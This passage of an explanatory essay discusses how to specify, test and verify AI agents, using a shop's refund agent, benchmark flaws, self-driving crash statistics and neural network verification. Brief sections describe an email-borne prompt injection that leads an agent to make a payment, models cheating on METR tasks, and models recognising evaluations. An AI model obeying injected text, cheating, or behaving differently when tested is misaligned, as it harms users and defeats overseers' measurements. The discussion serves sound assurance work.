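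The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because incomplete work can pass them. It attributes the problem partly to the origin of the tests. Programmers wrote them, after long discussions with one another, to check one particular change to their own project. The tests were not written to define what any acceptable solution must do, and they still did not define it after three rounds of expert review.

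### Tests that an idle agent can pass

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer service benchmark with tasks very close to those of the refund agent. Agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This avoids judging the conversation itself, which can go well in many different ways.

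In some of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 35%. The flaw is smaller in the shop tasks, where an idle agent passes 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

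Yao and colleagues had warned that their check was necessary but not sufficient. An agent could process a customer's return without her explicit consent, which breaks the policy, and the database would still look correct. To address both faults, the shop's test for a refusal should require the agent to tell the customer the correct reason, and its test for a payment should cover the steps that led to it. The shop should also run the whole set of tests on an agent that does nothing, which takes very little work.

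### Only that task

Bryson also wanted people to know that a system would do nothing besides its task. The shop's specification forbids two things, but it could forbid many more, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, changing the price of a coat, ordering new stock or insulting a customer. However long the list grew, it would omit anything the shop had not thought of.

Engineers can avoid this problem by listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The refund agent might have four tools, for looking up an order, reading the policy, paying a refund and referring a request to a person. It has no tool for changing prices, so it cannot change the price of a coat, even if nobody foresaw that it might try.

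*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) recommends applying least privilege inside each tool as well, for example by limiting the amount and recipient of a payment and how much data the tool returns. Code outside the model has to enforce these limits. If the shop only instructs the agent never to pay more than 200 euros, the agent will probably comply, but a learned component offers no guarantee, and a persuasive customer may talk the agent into an exception. A payment tool written in ordinary code can reject any amount above 200 euros, whatever the customer says. Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account".

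Some rules are harder to build into a tool. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the software rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But the agent has to work out from the customer's membership status and cabin class how many bags she must pay for, and the software accepts whatever number the agent enters.

For the refund agent, the results are mixed:

| Possible failure | Can a permission limit prevent it? |
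|---|---|
| A refund of 201 euros | Yes, the payment tool rejects it |
| A refund on an order 120 days old | Yes, the payment tool checks the date |
| Reading stored card numbers | Yes, but a customer may still type hers into a message |
| Three refunds of 150 euros on one 150-euro order | Only if the tool adds up earlier refunds |
| A refund of 40 euros to the wrong person | Not in general |

Suppose two customers are called Maria Rossi, and the agent opens the wrong one's order. The order is 20 days old, the sum is 40 euros, and the agent has permission to pay refunds, so every check succeeds and the money goes to someone who never asked for it. Surapani and colleagues describe this as the gap between permission to use a tool and authority to use it for a particular task on behalf of a particular user. The shop could prevent this mix-up by making customers log in and showing the agent only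 the logged-in customer's orders, but the agent still could not tell Maria Rossi from someone using her stolen password.

An attacker can also exploit this gap. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority on another person's behalf. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment service accepts the valid credentials and pays. A cap of 200 euros would limit the loss from each such payment but would not prevent the payments.

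Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can email a confidential file, although neither permission looks dangerous alone. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and list limiting such cumulative effects as one of the main unsolved problems. A shop can cap the total its agent pays in a day, which is crude but effective because payments are easy to add up, but there is no obvious way to total the information an agent discloses.

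Permissions therefore give the shop a weaker assurance than Bryson asked for. If the code that enforces them is sound, the shop can know that the agent will do nothing outside its permissions. But it can still only estimate how often the agent will do something wrong within them.

### Can a general-purpose model have a specification?

The refund agent is a favourable case because the shop knew what it wanted done. The language model inside the agent can also write sonnets, explain tax law and repair software, and its developer could not state the required result for each of these, let alone for requests nobody has made yet. Similarly, iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, which summarises an international standard on operating domains, says that a vehicle at the highest level of automation has an unlimited domain because it can operate everywhere. Its makers cannot claim a narrower domain without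 giving up their goal of building such a vehicle.

Stoica and colleagues blame the generality of language models and the ambiguity of ordinary language. They imagine a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. She means to drive from Venice in California to Paris in Texas, but the model gives her the flight time from Italy to France. Nobody can measure how often a model answers such questions correctly without first deciding what the questions mean. But Stoica and colleagues also count the ability to handle vague requests among the main strengths of language models, so a developer that removed it would have a worse product. Developers do train models on written rules against harmful outputs, but these rules cover only some of the forbidden actions in a specification and not the required result.

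A defender of Bryson can reply that the shop is offering its customers refunds, not a model, so it does not need a specification for the model. It can specify the refund use completely and ignore the sonnets. The reply fits one of the failures that Stoica and colleagues list, in which a Chevrolet customer service chatbot agreed to sell someone a late-model car for one dollar. The model's generality made the offer possible, but someone could still have set a minimum price and checked each offer against it.

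This seems right for the shop, though it creates a continuing duty. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the policy. If any of these changes, the company must record the change and retest whatever it affects. If a shop rents its model, the developer may replace it, and earlier test results would then be for an agent the shop no longer uses.

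The reply is much weaker when the deployed use is as broad as the model. A company that sells a personal assistant to "sort out your inbox" can limit its permissions and make it ask before it deletes anything. It cannot state the required result, because each user does that with each request, often in half a sentence. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask what the user means, or state its assumptions so that she can correct them. Either would help her get what she wanted, but the company would still have no fixed task on which to claim an error rate. For these products, Bryson's assumption that somebody can state the task therefore holds only in part. The company could still follow the York guidance for vehicles and restrict the product until it can defend a claim about it, for instance by selling an assistant that only files receipts.

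## Measuring how reliably the task is done

Once the shop has decided what counts as a wrong refund, someone can count them. Bryson claims that people can know how likely a system is to perform its task. For the refund agent, this becomes the statistical question of how many refunds someone must check before the shop can say that the agent gets at most 1 in 1,000 wrong.

### What a clean test proves

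If the agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it handles n refund requests in a row correctly is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1 time in 100 would get through 100 requests without a mistake 37% of the time, so a test of 100 requests with no failures does little to rule out such an agent. The same agent would get through 300 requests without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. They look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be just 5% likely, and treat any higher rate as ruled out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

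p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula requires 2,995 clean cases. That is about eight weeks of the shop's refunds, and a clerk would need 250 hours to check them at five minutes each.

The 95% means that if the agent's failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a test this long would expose at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is good enough. To calculate that probability, the shop would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how good the agent was likely to be.

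A good agent can easily fail this test. One that makes a mistake in only 1 case in 2,000, half the rate the shop allows, would complete 2,995 cases without a mistake just 22% of the time. The shop could decide in advance to accept one mistake, but it would then need about 4,740 cases.

A clean test result is weaker evidence if the company made several attempts to get it. Suppose a company tests ten agents on 3,000 tasks each, and every agent has a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of them finishes without a failure by luck. A regulator who sees a clean result should therefore ask how many tests the company ran before it.

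### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the study, Google's test fleet had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

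That is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also worked out harder versions, and did the same for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
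| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016) concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe through test driving alone before selling them, and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that would change as evidence came in. Waiting for proof also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) weighed the possibility that allowing the cars on the road earlier might help them reach the average human's standard sooner, and save more lives overall, against the risk that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

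Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since collected much of the missing evidence by carrying passengers. In September, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The exact figure on its safety page is 271.3 million, across Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

That is just short of 275 million miles, but the question about deaths is still far from settled. Kalra and Paddock's figure assumes no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's main comparison also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how deaths alone compare. In that category the company reports 95% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of the 58 predicted from the human rate. For crashes with any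 reported injury, the reduction is 82%, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024.

Luck cannot explain gaps this large, because when the observed count is 3, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number reaches only to about 9. The human benchmark is more debatable. Waymo takes it from police reports and raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's result is good evidence that its cars make these roads safer, but weaker evidence that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

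The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit, independently studied an earlier part of the record, covering about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the research some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform people. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and that others ran into them 40% less often. These figures make it hard to argue that Waymo's cars avoid blame by braking oddly and letting others hit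 them.

The institute also had crash reports from other companies, but it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because only Waymo's mileage was available. Pan and colleagues make the same point about AI incidents in general. Failure reports help engineers classify causes, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how much the system was used. An accountable company therefore has to publish usage figures, such as miles driven or refunds handled, along with its system's failures.

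### One failure in a billion

Engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear reactors have traditionally wanted a far lower chance of failure, between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical test can establish such a figure. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli use an even stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

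Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a program is either right or wrong for each input. But the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures occur at random. The same is true of a learned component.

Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the line and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

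The other shortcut is to run several versions of the program, written by separate teams, and let them outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 10,000, and fail independently, both will fail on only 1 in 100 million. But engineers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure to confirm that rate by testing, so the figure rests on assuming independence rather than on test results. That assumption looks especially doubtful for AI systems. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

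Reliability is easier to test in office work than in flight control, because a flight computer takes in ten or more inputs a second and so has many chances to fail in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers could check the same target in 1.32 years for a system that received one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For a system that handles refunds, deciding this would take nearly all the testing time.

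Software engineer Bev Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The shop's limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest enough for its testers to establish in a few months.

### What an average hides

The shop's limit is an average over all refunds, and agents with the same average can behave very differently. Imagine three agents that each succeed 90% of the time. The shop gives each of them the same request eight times over, and repeats this for every kind of request:

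| Agent | Success on each kind of request | Chance that all eight runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 90% on every kind | 43% |
| Mixed | 100% on half the kinds, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| Predictable | 100% on nine kinds in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every request, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. Another agent might also average 90% by always succeeding on half the requests and succeeding 80% of the time on the rest. Its chance of eight straight successes is 100% on the first half and 0.8^8, or 17%, on the second, for an average of 58%. Yao and colleagues, who created the τ-bench customer service benchmark, call the average chance that all k runs of a task succeed pass^k.

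Consistency across eight runs of the same request matters to a shop, even though no customer submits a request eight times, because the shop can correct for the predictable agent's mistakes more easily. Once testers find that it always mishandles orders paid for with gift cards, for example, the shop can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The even agent could make a mistake on any request, so a clerk would have to check every refund. It would also pay one customer and refuse another whose case was identical, which the shop would find hard to justify to the customer it refused.

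### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Researchers at Princeton University have turned this idea into a set of measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and divided it into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
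| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faults in the tools, changes in data formats, and rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and how well it does both together |
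| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

To measure consistency of outcome, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The even agent in the earlier table would score 0.64 and the predictable agent 1, although both succeed 90% of the time.

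Robustness is the number of tasks an agent completes under changed conditions divided by the number it completes under normal conditions, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80 tasks under normal conditions but 72 after someone rewords the instructions, it scores 72/80, or 0.9.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is after it finishes each task. The main score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it got right and 0.81 on one it got wrong. They also measure separately whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration) and whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right (discrimination). An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk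 can't use its confidence to find the mistakes.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent with violations in 4% of tasks and an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average. An agent that exposed a customer's card number in 1 task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on safety. The researchers recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a separate, hard constraint. A company that follows their method should also publish the violations themselves.

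### Fifteen models, two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the data formats. Another language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

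Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a problem.

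The agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. This is a concern for the shop because its customers will rarely describe a faulty kettle in the words its testers used. Calibration improved noticeably. The agents' ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

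Recent models broke fewer rules, and severe breaches were rare. The most common violation in the customer service tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

Measuring consistency separately from accuracy matters less as agents approach 100% accuracy. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task will complete a task eight times in a row 92% of the time, and an agent that always succeeds has no inconsistency to measure. But agents are still well short of that on difficult tasks, and a shop deciding this year whether to check every refund needs to know where the errors fall.

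The study has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They used only two benchmarks, a small sample of what agents do, and ran each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. The newest models they tested include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the findings may not hold for later models. An overall score of 0.8 does not mean that the agent handles 80% of requests correctly, so the shop could use the score to compare agents but not to show that one meets its specification.

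### Trials that are not independent

The formula for clean tests multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if one result does not affect the chance of another. Testers can break this condition without noticing. Suppose the shop writes 30 refund stories and produces 100 versions of each by changing the names and dates. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other 99 correctly too. In the worst case, the 3,000 cases amount to only 30 independent trials, and a perfect result would leave open a failure rate as high as 9.5%.

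The same caution applies to benchmarks. An agent with a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks could still have a failure rate of about 11%, even if the tasks were a random sample of real requests. Running each task five times shows how consistent the agent is, but the 130 runs still cover only 26 situations.

Failures in live use also tend to come in clusters. An agent may go months without paying a wrong refund, then pay fifty before anyone notices that someone has loaded the wrong price list.

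### When real use differs from the test

A test result applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the agent gets 1 in 2,000 ordinary refunds wrong, but 1 in 50 gift refunds, where the person asking is not the person who paid. If gifts make up 1% of the test cases, the overall failure rate is 0.7 in 1,000, which is within the shop's limit. In January, when gifts might make up 20% of requests, the rate would be 4.4 in 1,000, even though the agent handles each kind of refund as reliably as before. Researchers call this difference between the cases in testing and in use "distribution shift".

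Crash rates depend heavily on where the cars drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco it serves and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company could lower its overall crash rate just by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, so Waymo compares its cars with local human drivers. Even that comparison covers only the conditions its cars have driven in. None of its five areas gets much snow, so its 271 million miles are poor evidence of how its cars would handle a blizzard in Minneapolis.

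The shop can reduce the problem by measuring each kind of request separately and recalculating the average when the mix changes, but it can't do this for kinds nobody has thought of. An average also means little against fraudsters, because someone who finds out that the agent always accepts a certain story will tell it every time. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements.

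### When the system changes

The shop pays about 1,670 refunds a month and has to retest the agent after each change. If it updates the agent every month and relies on live results alone, even a month without errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of only about 1.8 in 1,000, and the count restarts with the next update. The shop could never show a rate below 1 in 1,000 this way, so it has to run its 2,995 test cases before each update.

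Most updates are small, so treating each one as a new system would be wasteful. Waymo combines miles driven across years of software releases, which is reasonable if each release drives at least as well as the last. But the crash total can't establish that, because a new fault might take millions of miles to appear in it. The company needs other evidence about each release, such as tests on situations that caused problems before.

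### Who decides what counts as success

Everything so far assumes that someone can recognise a failure. If the shop's checker notices only 70% of wrong refunds, finding no failures in 2,995 cases supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.4 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The shop would need about 4,280 cases to support the lower limit. False alarms are less dangerous. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of correct refunds, a clerk has to recheck about 30 of the 2,995 cases.

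Flawed answer keys distort measures of predictability as well as the success rate. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty airline tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability rose for almost all of them. Agents had looked overconfident when they confidently gave a right answer that the key marked wrong. The institute that studied Waymo faced a similar problem, since driverless car companies report even the lightest contact. Its researchers had to read crash descriptions and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

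The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change their results. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the results robust.

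More trials would not settle which figure is right, because the disagreement is over what the model was supposed to do. For an employer whose specification forbids cheating, the lowest estimate seems to be the relevant one, because an attempt that cheats is a failure however good the output looks. Whichever figure is used, a 50% success rate is far below what a shop needs from an agent that pays out money.

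### Systems that behave differently in tests

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories had measured the emissions correctly, and further tests of the same kind would have produced the same results.

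A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to, because invented customers have neat names and tidy problems, and the model has read a great deal about how people evaluate models. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. This does not prove that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But if it does, a million trials without a failure would show only that it rarely fails when it believes it is being tested.

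The shop's best response is to check real refunds as well as invented cases. It can choose 3,000 refunds at random after the agent has paid them and have a clerk check each one. These cases come from real use, involve the version of the agent that customers are dealing with, and give the agent no test to recognise. The shop still needs a competent clerk. It also learns of each mistake only after the money has gone, which is tolerable for a 40-euro refund.

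The specification says the agent must never read card data, so no breach rate above zero is tolerable. If the agent pays 20,000 refunds in a year without reading a card number, the 95% upper limit on its breach rate is still about 1 in 6,700, or three breaches a year. The limit is about 3/n after n refunds without a breach, so a second such year would halve it, but no number of refunds would bring it to zero.

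## Proving properties of a neural network

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, whereas each test covers only one. To verify a neural network f formally, engineers specify a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, then prove that f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

For a network that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft, X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Y might contain every piece of advice except "no need to turn". For an image classifier, X usually contains one photograph and all its slightly altered copies, and Y contains the outputs that give the right label. A property like this may not be the one people need. Because the inputs are usually real numbers, X is usually infinite, so nobody can test every input in it.

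### A proof by hand

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and often applies a function called ReLU, written max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Here is a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

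y = h1 + h2

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the engineers want to prove that y is never more than 0.2. A person can see this is true because y is the distance between x1 and x2, but a general method has to work it out from the equations.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could have. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of h2, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. In fact, y cannot reach 0.4, because h1 and h2 would both have to be 0.2, which would require x1 to be both larger and smaller than x2. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it treats the two neurons separately.

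We can prove the property by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is zero and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If x1 is smaller, then h1 is zero and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 0.2. Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them.

### Why splitting can take too long

A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum along, or off. Once a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) has fixed each neuron as on or off, only linear equations remain, which computers solve quickly. But n neurons that could be either on or off have up to 2^n combinations. With 50 such neurons, a computer checking a million combinations a second would need about 36 years. With 300, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

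Many of these combinations never arise. The two neurons in the example can never both be on, which rules out one of their four combinations. A verifier also doesn't need to split a neuron whose sum stays positive, or stays negative, throughout X.

Even so, no method is likely to be fast on every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that breaks a given property. Nobody has found a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

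Part of the proof shows that a network can represent a logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to make all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if that clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons for each letter can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, since for a in the range 0 to 1, max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1. An input in that range that makes all these quantities zero is a solution to the puzzle. If a verifier could quickly prove or refute the statement "no such input exists" for every network, it could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

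NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and actual problems are often much easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. The contest included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 letters each, and three verifiers solved every one.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

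The leading verifiers try to avoid splitting by calculating tighter bounds. They bound each neuron's output between two linear functions of its input, rather than giving it a fixed range. This preserves some of the relationships between values that interval arithmetic loses.

The difference z = x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Over that range, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line joining its two ends, so h1 ≤ 0.5z + 0.1. Similarly, h2 ≤ −0.5z + 0.1. When the verifier adds the two bounds, the z terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 0.2, which proves the property without any splitting.

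They are not always enough. Suppose the engineers replace the second neuron with h3 = max(0, z − 0.1) and the output with y = h1 − h3. The new network caps the difference between the inputs at 0.1, so y is never more than 0.1. Interval arithmetic only shows that y ≤ 0.2. To do better, the verifier needs a lower line for h3, because the network subtracts it. Any line α(z − 0.1) will do, if its slope α is between 0 and 1. The best choice is α = 0.5, which gives

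y ≤ (0.5z + 0.1) − 0.5(z − 0.1) = 0.15

This bound is better but still too loose, so the verifier splits on the sign of z. If z is negative, both neurons are off and y is zero. Otherwise h1 equals z exactly, and choosing α = 1 gives y ≤ z − (z − 0.1) = 0.1, which completes the proof.

Programmers call this procedure branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound and stops if that bound proves the property. If not, it splits the problem, calculates a new bound for each part, and splits again only those parts whose bounds still don't prove the property. One good bound can remove the need to check millions of combinations individually. If the property is false, the search should eventually find a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

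The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works this way on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to slopes like the one above, which it adjusts step by step to tighten the bounds, and the β refers to how it uses information from each split. NeuralSAT, another verifier, borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles and learns from combinations that fail to avoid repeating them. Several verifiers look for a counterexample first, because finding one makes a proof unnecessary. When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can split their ranges instead of the neurons, for example by treating 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 separately.

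### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes the property. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete, as in the example, where its bounds were correct but could not settle the question. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, but it may take centuries to finish.

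Some tools give up soundness. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

Soundness matters more to a regulator than completeness. If an incomplete verifier returns "unknown", she knows that the company has no proof yet, but a false report of a proof may lead her to approve a dangerous system. The contest's scoring reflects this, since a verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for "unknown", but loses 150 for a wrong answer.

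### From days to minutes

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLU neurons. Reluplex lets a trial solution temporarily break the rule for a ReLU neuron, then tries to repair the violation. It splits the neuron into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail.

The verification method was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier version stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for turning gently or sharply to the left or right, or not turning. The system recommends the option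 with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One is that "no need to turn" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Verifying a property took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished.

At the 2025 contest, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a network and a property. Three verifiers settled all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. A refutation is also useful, because the counterexample is a specific arrangement of two aircraft that engineers can study. The exercise is now routine enough to be a step in a software tutorial, MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

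### How large a network can be

Eight teams entered the 2025 contest, and one withdrew. The organisers scored verifiers on 16 regular sets of problems, which at least half the participants had voted to include, and 9 extended sets, which got fewer votes. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems (95%) and about 81% of the extended ones.

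The overall percentage depends heavily on which problems people submit. One set of tiny networks for classifying sentences made up 40% of the regular problems, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Results for individual sets give a better picture:

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
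| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network, VGGNet16, was not the hardest to verify. Some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. When X is that small, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout it, so there is little to split. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer problem sets had removed images that a basic method could verify. The low scores on those sets therefore don't mean that verification fails on a third of ordinary photographs.

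A company verifying a neural network should probably try more than one tool. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a study from Leiden University, found that the best verifiers complement each other and that none is consistently ahead. In the 2022 contest, two tools with competitive results each solved many problems that the other could not.

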